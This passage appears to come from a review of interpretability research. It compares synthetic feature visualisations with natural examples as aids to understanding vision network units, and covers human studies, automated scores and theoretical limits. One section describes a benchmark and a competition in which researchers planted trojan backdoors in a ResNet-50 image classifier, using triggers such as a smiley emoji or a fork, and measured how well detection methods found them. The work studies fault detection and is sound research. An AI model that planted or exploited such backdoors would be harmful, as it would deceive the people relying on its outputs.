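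The experiment covered 18 InceptionV1 units, two from each of nine layers, and 323 crowdworkers took part. Each participant saw one of five types of reference:

- **Synthetic:** nine varied images made with the 2017 recipe.
- **Natural:** nine of the photographs that activate the unit most.
- **Mixed:** five natural examples and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** natural examples in which everything is blurred except the patch that matters most to the unit.
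- **None:** no reference images.

After excluding people who failed checks on their attention and understanding, Zimmermann and colleagues analysed 50 participants for each type of reference. Accuracy was 60% with no references, about 67% with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with the three alternatives. All four types differed significantly from having no references, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

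Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than natural examples, even though natural examples are supposed to be worse at revealing causes. People scored 60% without references, guessing from the query images alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given about 63%, as would choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. With reference images, people scored only about four percentage points higher than these simple rules would have.

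The result is weaker evidence that the four types are equally informative. The uncertainty in each score was about three to five points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. The task may also have been too hard to reveal differences between the references. The blurred images make it nearly explicit which part of each photograph matters, yet they helped no more than the others. Even the study's two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. If people cannot use the information even when it is highlighted, a low score with synthetic images does not necessarily mean that those images lack it.

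The size of the square also limits the test. A square that covers 40% of the image's width can hide a dog's whole head, including the snout, eyes and fur. The test can then show whether participants know that the head matters more than the lawn, but often not whether they know which part of the head matters. Feature visualisation is supposed to be most useful for these finer distinctions. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size and shape limit the test's precision, and suggest more complex changes to the images.

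They checked two other possible problems. The network's five most likely labels for the covered and original photographs overlapped in 97.8% of cases, which suggests that covering part of a photograph with a square did not make it so unnatural that the network as a whole responded abnormally. The query image also seldom had the same ImageNet label as the reference images, so participants probably did not do well just by recognising that it belonged to the same class as the natural examples.

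Participants took about four to nine seconds per trial on average, and longer when they had reference images to look at. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as evidence that participants thought about their answers, which matters because careless participants could also produce similar scores in every condition. Participants agreed with one another more often than chance, but those who saw synthetic images agreed less, perhaps because people are less used to such images and notice different things in them.

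Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the type of reference. One unit in mixed5a, which seemed to respond to yellow and black, was easy to predict with any type. For one unit in mixed3b, participants did clearly worse than chance, so they must have consistently chosen the wrong part of the picture. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

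Much of the advantage of natural examples in the first task may have come from matching whole scenes. They had a clear advantage when the query images were different photographs (ten points in the first laboratory experiment), but none in the occlusion task, where the query images were copies of one photograph. The comparison is only suggestive, because the occlusion task was also much harder. The synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe did not beat natural examples in either task.

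### Would better synthetic images change the result?

Both studies used only the 2017 recipe, with the same settings for every layer. Fel and colleagues tested their own method, MACO, in a version of the occlusion task. They studied output units for 19 classes, including "peacock", "cowboy boot" and "broccoli", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants saw MACO images with or without the transparency mask, images from the 2017 recipe, or no visualisation.

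In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no synthetic images still answered correctly in 83% of trials, because one of the two squares often covered only background and made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues placed that square on another object or on a different part of the same object. The task's difficulty therefore depends heavily on where the squares are.

The analysis of the main experiment covered 174 participants. Compared with no images, MACO images with the mask about doubled the odds of a correct answer, and those without it multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Doubling the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 75%, for example. Images from the 2017 method did not improve the odds significantly.

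The choice of method evidently matters, and the earlier experiments may underestimate what synthetic images can do. However, Fel and colleagues did not include natural examples, so their results don't show whether MACO would have beaten the simple baseline. They also tested only output units. If participants recognise a peacock in the synthetic images, they only have to choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible. A unit in the middle of a network may detect something that has no name, which makes it harder to recognise in the query image.

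Görgün and colleagues used the same protocol in one of their user studies of VITAL, but they didn't report a comparison with natural examples either. Wherever researchers tested both, natural examples worked at least as well as synthetic images. Researchers have not yet made that comparison for the newer methods in these tasks.

### Natural examples depend on the dataset

Natural examples can show only what a particular dataset contains, so examples from a different dataset may lead to a different interpretation of the same unit. These experiments could not reveal that weakness.

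Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these sources would have found a clear and convincing theme.

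Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem in other neurons. They examined 25 neurons using four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

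One cause is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 3 for a question about a song and by 2 for a date at the start of a sentence. On a website full of questions, the top examples will be questions about songs. In an encyclopedia, which contains few such questions, the top examples will be sentences that begin with dates. A description of the neuron based on either dataset would be correct but incomplete.

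A description could also be entirely wrong if the top examples share a subject that has little to do with the neuron. This may happen because BERT represents similar sentences with similar lists of numbers, so if one sentence activates a neuron strongly, others on the same subject probably will too. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random combinations of neurons about as often as for single neurons, which supports this explanation. They also think annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. The six annotators ranged from finding about one pattern for every two sets to more than one per set.

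Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its use of the Pile, a corpus assembled from many sources, makes such illusions less likely, but acknowledges that they could still occur. It reports that its top examples for each neuron came from at least two of these sources. Mixing sources does not necessarily solve the problem. With the invented neuron, if a mixed corpus contains enough questions about songs, they will take all the top places and hide the dates. Looking at the top examples from each source separately would reveal both.

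The only "neurons" the study examined were the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence in BERT's last layer. It did not examine units in the hidden layer of an MLP, which may be easier to interpret individually. Bolukbasi and colleagues also left it to others to look for the same illusion in images.

Similar problems could affect image classifiers. In both InceptionV1 studies, the natural reference images and the query images came from ImageNet, the network's training data. If ImageNet usually shows an object against a certain background, that background will appear in both the references and the queries, and participants can use it to answer correctly. The same references might mislead them if the queries were medical scans or drawings. Synthetic images are not drawn from a dataset, so they might be more useful for unfamiliar inputs. An experiment could test this by taking the references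 from one dataset and the queries from another.

### A person's time and a computer's time

Participants saved 3.7 seconds per judgement with natural examples, which would amount to about an hour over 1,000 judgements. This saving is in the time a person needs to use an explanation, not the time a computer needs to produce it.

Synthetic images require a separate optimisation for each unit. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per image. VITAL takes about 40 seconds for an image of a class and two to three minutes for one of an internal unit. At 25 seconds per image, making nine MACO images per unit, one after another, would take almost four minutes for one unit and 32 hours for all 512 channels of a layer such as mixed4b.

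As with text, a single pass through a dataset provides natural examples for every unit. The 2017 recipe runs each image through the network 2,560 times, so nine images for one unit take 23,040 runs. Ranking ImageNet's validation set takes 50,000 runs for all the units. By this count, ranking photographs takes less computing than synthesis for three or more units, even without counting the gradients that synthesis requires.

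Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor to produce all the images for their occlusion experiment. This total includes the reference images and the search for where to put the squares, so it does not show how long each type of reference image took to produce.

Synthetic images can still take less work than real examples for someone studying only one or two units, or who has the network but no suitable dataset. VITAL loses much of this advantage for internal units, because it needs strongly activating patches from a dataset. If someone has already published the images for a network, the only work left is viewing them.

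Researchers who study vision transformers now often rely on natural examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that optimised images are less effective than real ones and tend to be harder to interpret in these networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) combined the two, giving participants a MACO image, nine natural examples and heat maps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. The mixed references in the occlusion task did no better than either type alone, so adding a synthetic image may not improve predictions. Colin and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it does, because every participant saw all three kinds of evidence.

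## More models, harder trials and objections to the prediction test

Both studies that compared synthetic images with natural examples used InceptionV1, which has 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the comparison on nine networks with up to 89 million parameters. They tested whether people understand the units of larger networks better, since larger networks might have less need for superposition. Networks trained on more photographs also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognise.

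### Nine networks and 130,000 answers

Besides InceptionV1, they tested ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. To see whether more data helps, they added a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained, like CLIP, on 400 million captioned images rather than the million or so photographs in ImageNet. The ninth network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

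Crowdworkers did the original task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

With natural examples, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1, although they are much better classifiers. Neither a larger network nor more training data made individual units easier to understand.

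Zimmermann and colleagues made synthetic images for seven networks, and in all seven these images led to lower accuracy than natural examples. They made none for the two transformers because the usual method gave incoherent images and they distrusted the one published adaptation, which seemed to work by adding large amounts of noise until something activated the unit.

The synthetic images may have done badly because the recipe suits only InceptionV1. The researchers tried to prevent this by adjusting two settings for every unit. They ran the search for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients became small. They then looked for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. The rest of the recipe stayed the same, so it may still have suited InceptionV1 better. Accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower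 for the better classifiers. Their units may be harder to understand, or the recipe may work less well on them.

Generating one batch of synthetic images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that generating these images for seven networks used 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while finding the natural examples for all nine networks used at most 9 kilowatt-hours.

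The study included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to test an idea from Engstrom and colleagues, who had obtained recognisable images from robust networks without a regulariser. With synthetic images, people did substantially better on its units than on those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly better than on those of any other network except InceptionV1. But natural examples were far more helpful. The noisiness of synthetic images therefore probably explains some, but not all, of their disadvantage.

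Participants also rated their confidence. More confident answers were more often right for almost every network when participants saw natural examples, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a synthetic image correctly.

### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran harder trials on the ordinary and CLIP-trained versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile instead of the very top, and chose the weakly activating one in the same way from the other end. The 99th percentile is still a high activation, because only about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set would activate the unit more.

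This small change sharply reduced accuracy with natural examples, and with synthetic images accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore tested only natural examples at the two harder levels, where accuracy fell further. Some units that people understood well in the standard task became difficult in the harder ones. A good score in the standard task thus shows that people can recognise a unit's most extreme photographs, but they may know little about how it responds to the other 99% of photographs.

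One might object that the harder task is unfair, because the strongest examples cannot prepare people for moderate ones if a unit responds to different things at different levels. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form a single smooth peak, without a separate cluster at the top, so they would expect units to behave the same way at all levels. This is weak evidence, because the curve can be smooth even if what the unit responds to changes, as in the shift from national symbols to ethnicity in CLIP's East Africa unit. Even if the objection correctly explains the errors, people who want to predict ordinary responses will still make them.

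### A score without human judges

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to crowdworkers. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would have cost about $25,000. Having a computer do the task would save money. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an early automated version, which compares a query image with each of a unit's nine strongest natural examples and uses the highest similarity.

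In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the machine interpretability score, which also uses the weakly activating references. It relies on DreamSim, a model trained to rate the similarity of two images as people would. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and a set of reference images E. The score first measures how much more each query image resembles the strong references, E⁺, than the weak ones, E⁻:

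Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then converts the difference between the two query images into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ(k[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant k sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. The researchers fitted it to a random 5% of the units that people had judged. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.3 for q⁺ and −0.1 for q⁻, a difference of 0.4. If k is 5, the probability is σ(2), or 0.88. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

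The scores closely match people's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across averages for whole networks. People's accuracy on each unit is uncertain because only about 30 people judged it, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across units.

They also tested whether the score could predict results in advance. From the units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that nobody had judged, they picked the 42 highest-scoring (easy) and 42 lowest-scoring (hard) units in each network. The easy groups averaged 0.99 and the hard groups about 0.6. In the task, 236 new participants were most accurate on the easy units, less accurate on randomly chosen units and least accurate on the hard ones.

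The researchers then scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. They estimate that using human judges would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest, and better classifiers tended to have lower scores. In a first comparison, the researchers found no systematic difference between a vision layer's own units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. All these results concern natural examples, which the researchers chose because they had helped people most.

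A score this close to people's accuracy also raises the possibility that the task tests the ability to match similar pictures more than an understanding of the unit. DreamSim only compares pictures, with no concept of what the unit detects. If it can do about as well as people on the same units, people may also be succeeding largely by matching pictures. The similar scores do not prove this, since people and DreamSim could succeed on the same trials for different reasons, but they give it some support.

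Other automatic scores measure different properties. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several themes. It also describes user studies that compare some of these measures with people's judgements.

### Answering by elimination

Participants can also use the weakly activating references to guess the answer without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if all nine references show corn and so does one of the two query images, the other query image is the better guess. Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps.

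Their control experiment used units from ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two of the nine networks in the 2023 study. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs show little or nothing about what excites the unit, so participants who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

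The difference between these two baselines matters when the networks are compared:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the uninformative images | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 leads by three points in the original task. After subtracting the baselines, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points. Colin and colleagues report ViT-B/32's gain as 27, which makes its lead four points. They conclude that ranking networks by raw accuracy can put them in the wrong order.

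Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. Elimination already brings people to 60% for ResNet-50, so the strong references can add at most 40 points, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, the two gains are practically equal. The 3.4-point reversal could also be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 3.7 points if every answer were independent. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original ranking, but it does not establish the opposite one.

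*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, recommends a similar subtraction, defining an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. For this task, the result depends on what counts as the explanation. Borowski and colleagues' participants were close to chance when they saw no reference images, so a baseline without images would not have revealed the shortcut, which appears only if the weak references stay on the screen.

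The objection affects every comparison between networks that uses this task. If elimination helps more with older networks, it could hide a real improvement in newer ones. The claim that scale brings no gain is therefore less secure than 76,000 answers suggest. However, the measured baselines differ by only 6.4 points, and Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference between networks would matter in practice only if it reached about ten points. Nobody has measured the baselines for the other seven networks. The machine interpretability score has the same weakness, because its formula gives a higher score when a query image does not resemble the weak references.

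Comparing natural examples with synthetic images is safer because it can be done within one network, though it is not entirely free of the problem. Colin and colleagues used real photographs as weak references, and photographs of corn are probably easier to rule out than a synthetic image that minimises a unit's activation. In the second laboratory experiment by Borowski and colleagues, adding weak references tended to help more when all the references were natural. Some of the gap in the standard task may therefore come from easier elimination.

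Elimination cannot explain the whole gap, because participants also did better with natural examples when they saw only strongly activating references. The occlusion result also stands, because that task did not use weak references, and so does the fall in accuracy with less extreme photographs. If anything, the possibility of elimination makes the high scores in the easy trials even weaker evidence of understanding.

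### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They used dictionary features from sparse autoencoders as targets. In a 2024 study of convolutional networks, they had found that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

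In the pointing task, participants learned about a feature and then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new photograph. The researchers compared the click with a heat map that estimates how much each part of the photograph contributes to the feature's activation. Because a feature that covers half the picture is easier to hit by luck than one that covers a small corner, they scored each click by its pixel's rank on the heat map, with a pixel of average value scoring 0.5.

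Let p be the share of pixels that rank below the clicked one, and m the share that rank below the average value. If p is at least m, the score is:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

For a lower p, the score falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0. Suppose a feature is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel that ranks above 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or 0.875. A click on one that ranks above only 40% scores 0.25.

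In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched patches of the nine photographs that activated the feature most. They also used a language model to measure the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

They tested six vision transformers. Two had learned to classify labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives median scores, with the pointing score as a percentage.

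| Model | Pointing | Match with photographs | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A description paired with the wrong feature would score about 0.19 on the match with photographs, and the highest scores were around 0.35, so the differences in that column are larger than they look.

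All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but were often wrong about them, and the model came last in pointing and agreement. This is a reason not to judge a method by how clear its images seem.

Features were easier to understand in models where they respond to small, well-defined areas. Ease of understanding was not significantly related to how well a model classified pictures or divided them into objects, but with only six models, a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected.

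The pointing scores also depend on the heat maps, which are themselves estimates. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks using a different heat-map method, ViT-B remained first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The pointing task alone is weak evidence of a large difference between ViT-B and the best foundation models. The descriptions give stronger support for one. CLIP was used to score them and was also one of the models tested, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models. ViT-B still had the best match among the five models of its size, and SigLIP the worst.

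Every participant saw a MACO image, natural examples and heat maps together, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the synthetic image. The heat maps already mark the relevant part of each example, which may be all a person needs to click on a similar part of a new photograph. Researchers could measure the MACO image's effect by withholding it from half the participants, without changing either task.

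### Finding faults that researchers planted

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary unit detects, so these experiments can only compare people's answers with activations or heat maps. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created cases with a known answer by planting trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger is present.

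They planted 12 trojans by continuing to train the network on photographs with altered labels:

- **Patches:** four trojans responded to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- **Styles:** four responded to the look of the whole image, such as a texture of jellybeans or elephant skin.
- **Natural features:** four responded to an ordinary object. A fork made the network answer "cicada", though only 30.8% of the time.

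The changes lowered the network's accuracy on normal photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would barely have revealed them. Synthetic images should be most useful in this situation, because ordinary photographs do not have smiley emojis pasted into them.

For each trojan, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 participants. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 trojans.

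| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Activation maximisation, inner neurons, Fourier coordinates | 12% |
| Activation maximisation, class output, Fourier coordinates | 12% |
| TABOR, an earlier method for finding trojans | 18% |
| Activation maximisation, inner neurons, pattern network | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| Activation maximisation, class output, pattern network | 37% |
| SNAFUE, patches from real photographs | 39% |
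| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42% |
| Patches from an image generator's adjusted code | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 49% |

People who saw images made with Fourier coordinates, as in the 2017 recipe, did no better than guessing. People did much better with images from a pattern network, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. For the smiley emoji, accuracy was 97% with the pattern network and 12% with Fourier coordinates. Both searches maximised the same class output, so whether people could see the fault depended on how the image was represented.

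Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the output. For each trojan, Casper and colleagues chose the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the target class's output. They suspect that a trigger usually activates a combination of neurons, and that many of the chosen neurons also respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

The most successful methods look for a patch that makes the network give the target label when pasted into many different photographs, rather than for whatever maximises the class output on its own. Two of the methods use an image generator to keep the patches recognisable. SNAFUE starts with such patches, then searches a large collection of real image patches for those that produce the most similar activations in the network, and keeps the ones that fool it best. This combination of synthesis and natural examples did slightly worse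 than synthesis alone.

Casper and colleagues did not test the simple baseline of ranking ordinary photographs by their score for a class. This could not have revealed the emoji, but it might have revealed the fork, because forks do appear in photographs and some of those might have scored unexpectedly high for "cicada". The benchmark therefore does not show that synthesis was necessary for finding natural features.

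Forced choices can be misleading here too. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of participants correctly chose jellybeans for one of the style trojans, perhaps because the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. The benchmark also has only 12 trojans. Networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

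CLIP, used as an automatic judge on the same multiple-choice questions, was much less accurate than people on the better methods. For patches from a generator's adjusted code, its average confidence in the right answer was 6%, while 47% of people chose that answer. The close match between DreamSim and people on natural photographs is therefore not a good reason to expect a computer to judge synthetic images equally well.

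*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition based on the benchmark. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the original trojans and to identify four secret ones, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. A team led by Yun set a new record by improving the method that retrains an image generator. Their version compares the faulty network with a normal one, which helps separate the trigger from features that belong to the class. They also identified all four secret triggers.

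Nicolson, the other entrant to find all four, used a list of words instead of synthetic images. His method, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to translate each word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. Words with a strong effect in the faulty network but not in a normal one are likely triggers. This is a strong result for a method that needs so little computing, but the method requires a normal network for comparison and a list that includes the right word.

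Tagade and Rumbelow's method, which uses few regularisers and a diversity term, was the closest to ordinary activation maximisation. They identified three of the four secret triggers but came last among the four entries that MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks on the original trojans. They had found that when they maximised the class output, stronger features learned from normal photographs of the class tended to hide the trigger. For example, an image generated for "bullfrog" can be full of frogs and contain no emoji, even though an emoji alone would produce the label. They changed the objective, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

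Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method helped people recognise each patch and natural feature. The style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues think current methods may be unable to show a style clearly, or people may not recognise a style trigger even when an image contains it.

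## What the strongest input cannot reveal about a unit

Even if activation maximisation always found a unit's strongest input and everyone interpreted that input correctly, they could still be badly wrong about how the unit responds to other inputs.

### Two units with the same extremes

Consider a unit whose only input, x, is the brightness of a grey square, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Here are two possible units:

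f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Units f and g both have their lowest activation, 0, for a black square and their highest, 1, for a white one. Activation maximisation therefore produces a white square for both. But at a brightness of 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Unit f responds strongly only to nearly white squares, while g responds strongly to almost any square that isn't nearly black.

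Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same predictions for both units. A prediction of 0.5 for the mid-grey square is wrong by about 0.499 for each, and any other prediction has a larger error for one of them. The two activations differ by 0.82 on average over all brightnesses, so any shared set of predictions has an average error of at least 0.41 for one of the units.

The top natural examples have the same weakness. In a collection of a thousand grey squares, the nine brightest would be the top nine for both units. A single mid-grey square would be enough to tell the units apart, and so would examples from across the range of activations.

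### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues studied this problem in general in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assume that a person knows the exact inputs that produce a unit's lowest and highest activations, as well as the activations themselves:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

This is more than feature visualisation normally provides, since a real search may stop at a local maximum. A decoder, D, is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation for every possible input. It could be a formula, a computer program or a person's way of interpreting synthetic images. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖, is the largest difference between the predicted and actual activation on any input.

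Proposition 1 states that some decoder always keeps the error within half the unit's range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This decoder predicts the halfway value for every input, without using the images at all. Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee anything better, even for units of some fairly simple types. For every decoder D and every unit f of such a type, there is another unit f′ of the same type with the same extremes, for which

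‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof uses pairs of ramps. For a unit with one input, the pair could be max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1, and 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x), which reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5, they differ by the whole range. A tiny neural network can compute either ramp, so knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network rules out neither. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help, because each ramp is the best fit for some set of training data.

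Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the decoder only has to predict whether a unit's activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. But for every decoder and every non-constant unit of the types covered, there is again a unit with the same extremes for which the decoder is wrong on at least one input.

The table shows when the extremes guarantee a correct prediction for every input.

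| What the person knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, even approximately? | Can they predict which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit, L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
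| It only rises or only falls as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, but a prediction may still be right. Some of these assumptions may help a little. For convex units, for example, no decoder can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range, but the theory does not rule out a guarantee between a quarter and a half.

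A limit on the slope helps if it is tight enough. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope can never exceed 1, it must rise in a straight line, which determines every value in between. If the slope can reach 2, both ramps are possible again.

The inputs that minimise and maximise a unit's activation do not determine its response to other inputs, even if the unit only computes a weighted sum. Suppose that one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ from two pixels, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units have their minimum when both pixels are black and their maximum when both are white. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

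This happens because the theory limits each pixel separately. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues instead limited the overall magnitude of the image, which makes the best image proportional to the weights. With a magnitude of 1, it would be about (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make weighted sums predictable. But units deeper in a network are not weighted sums of pixels, so this solution does not work for them.

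### Worst cases and real units

These worst-case theorems show that every way of interpreting the extremes fails for some possible unit, but not how many such units a trained network contains. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, though how often it does so is an open problem.

The theorems are compatible with the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, in which people who saw synthetic images did much better than chance. They had to choose between two photographs with extreme activations. In the same task with grey squares, they might choose between squares of brightness 0.05 and 0.95. Anyone who picks the lighter square will be right for both f and g, without knowing which unit is which or how either responds to mid-grey. This explanation also fits the later finding that accuracy fell sharply when the photographs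 were less extreme.

The way people interpret synthetic images may also work for many of the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues reply that observers cannot tell in advance whether they will interpret a particular unit correctly, and that interpreting some units correctly must mean misinterpreting others. That may be true across all possible units, but a trained network contains only a small fraction of them, and people might interpret most of those correctly.

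More direct evidence about real units comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. For each channel, they then ranked the photographs by activation and calculated how much of the total effect came from the top of the ranking:

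| Photographs included | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

A photograph in the top 100 thus had about eight times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of them that they accounted for very little of the total. The calculation counts helpful and harmful changes to the network alike, so small random effects add up when they might otherwise cancel out. This may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, though correcting for it probably wouldn't make the top 100 photographs dominant.

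The result is consistent with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that a language model worked almost normally without the weakest 92.2% of certain activations. The 7.8% they kept is a far larger share than the top 100 photographs, which make up 0.2%.

Oikarinen and Weng also show that looking only at a unit's highest activations can miss some of what it responds to. One channel in the network's last block activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A search for its strongest input would probably find only the snow. Another channel responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, so "bird" would be a reasonable label at every level.

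Their solution is to describe a unit by a weighted list of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One list begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the unit's response to a new photograph, a second model estimates how likely each concept is to be present, multiplies these probabilities by the weights and adds the results. When they replaced the real activations with these predictions, the lists scored more than three times as high as earlier automated descriptions.

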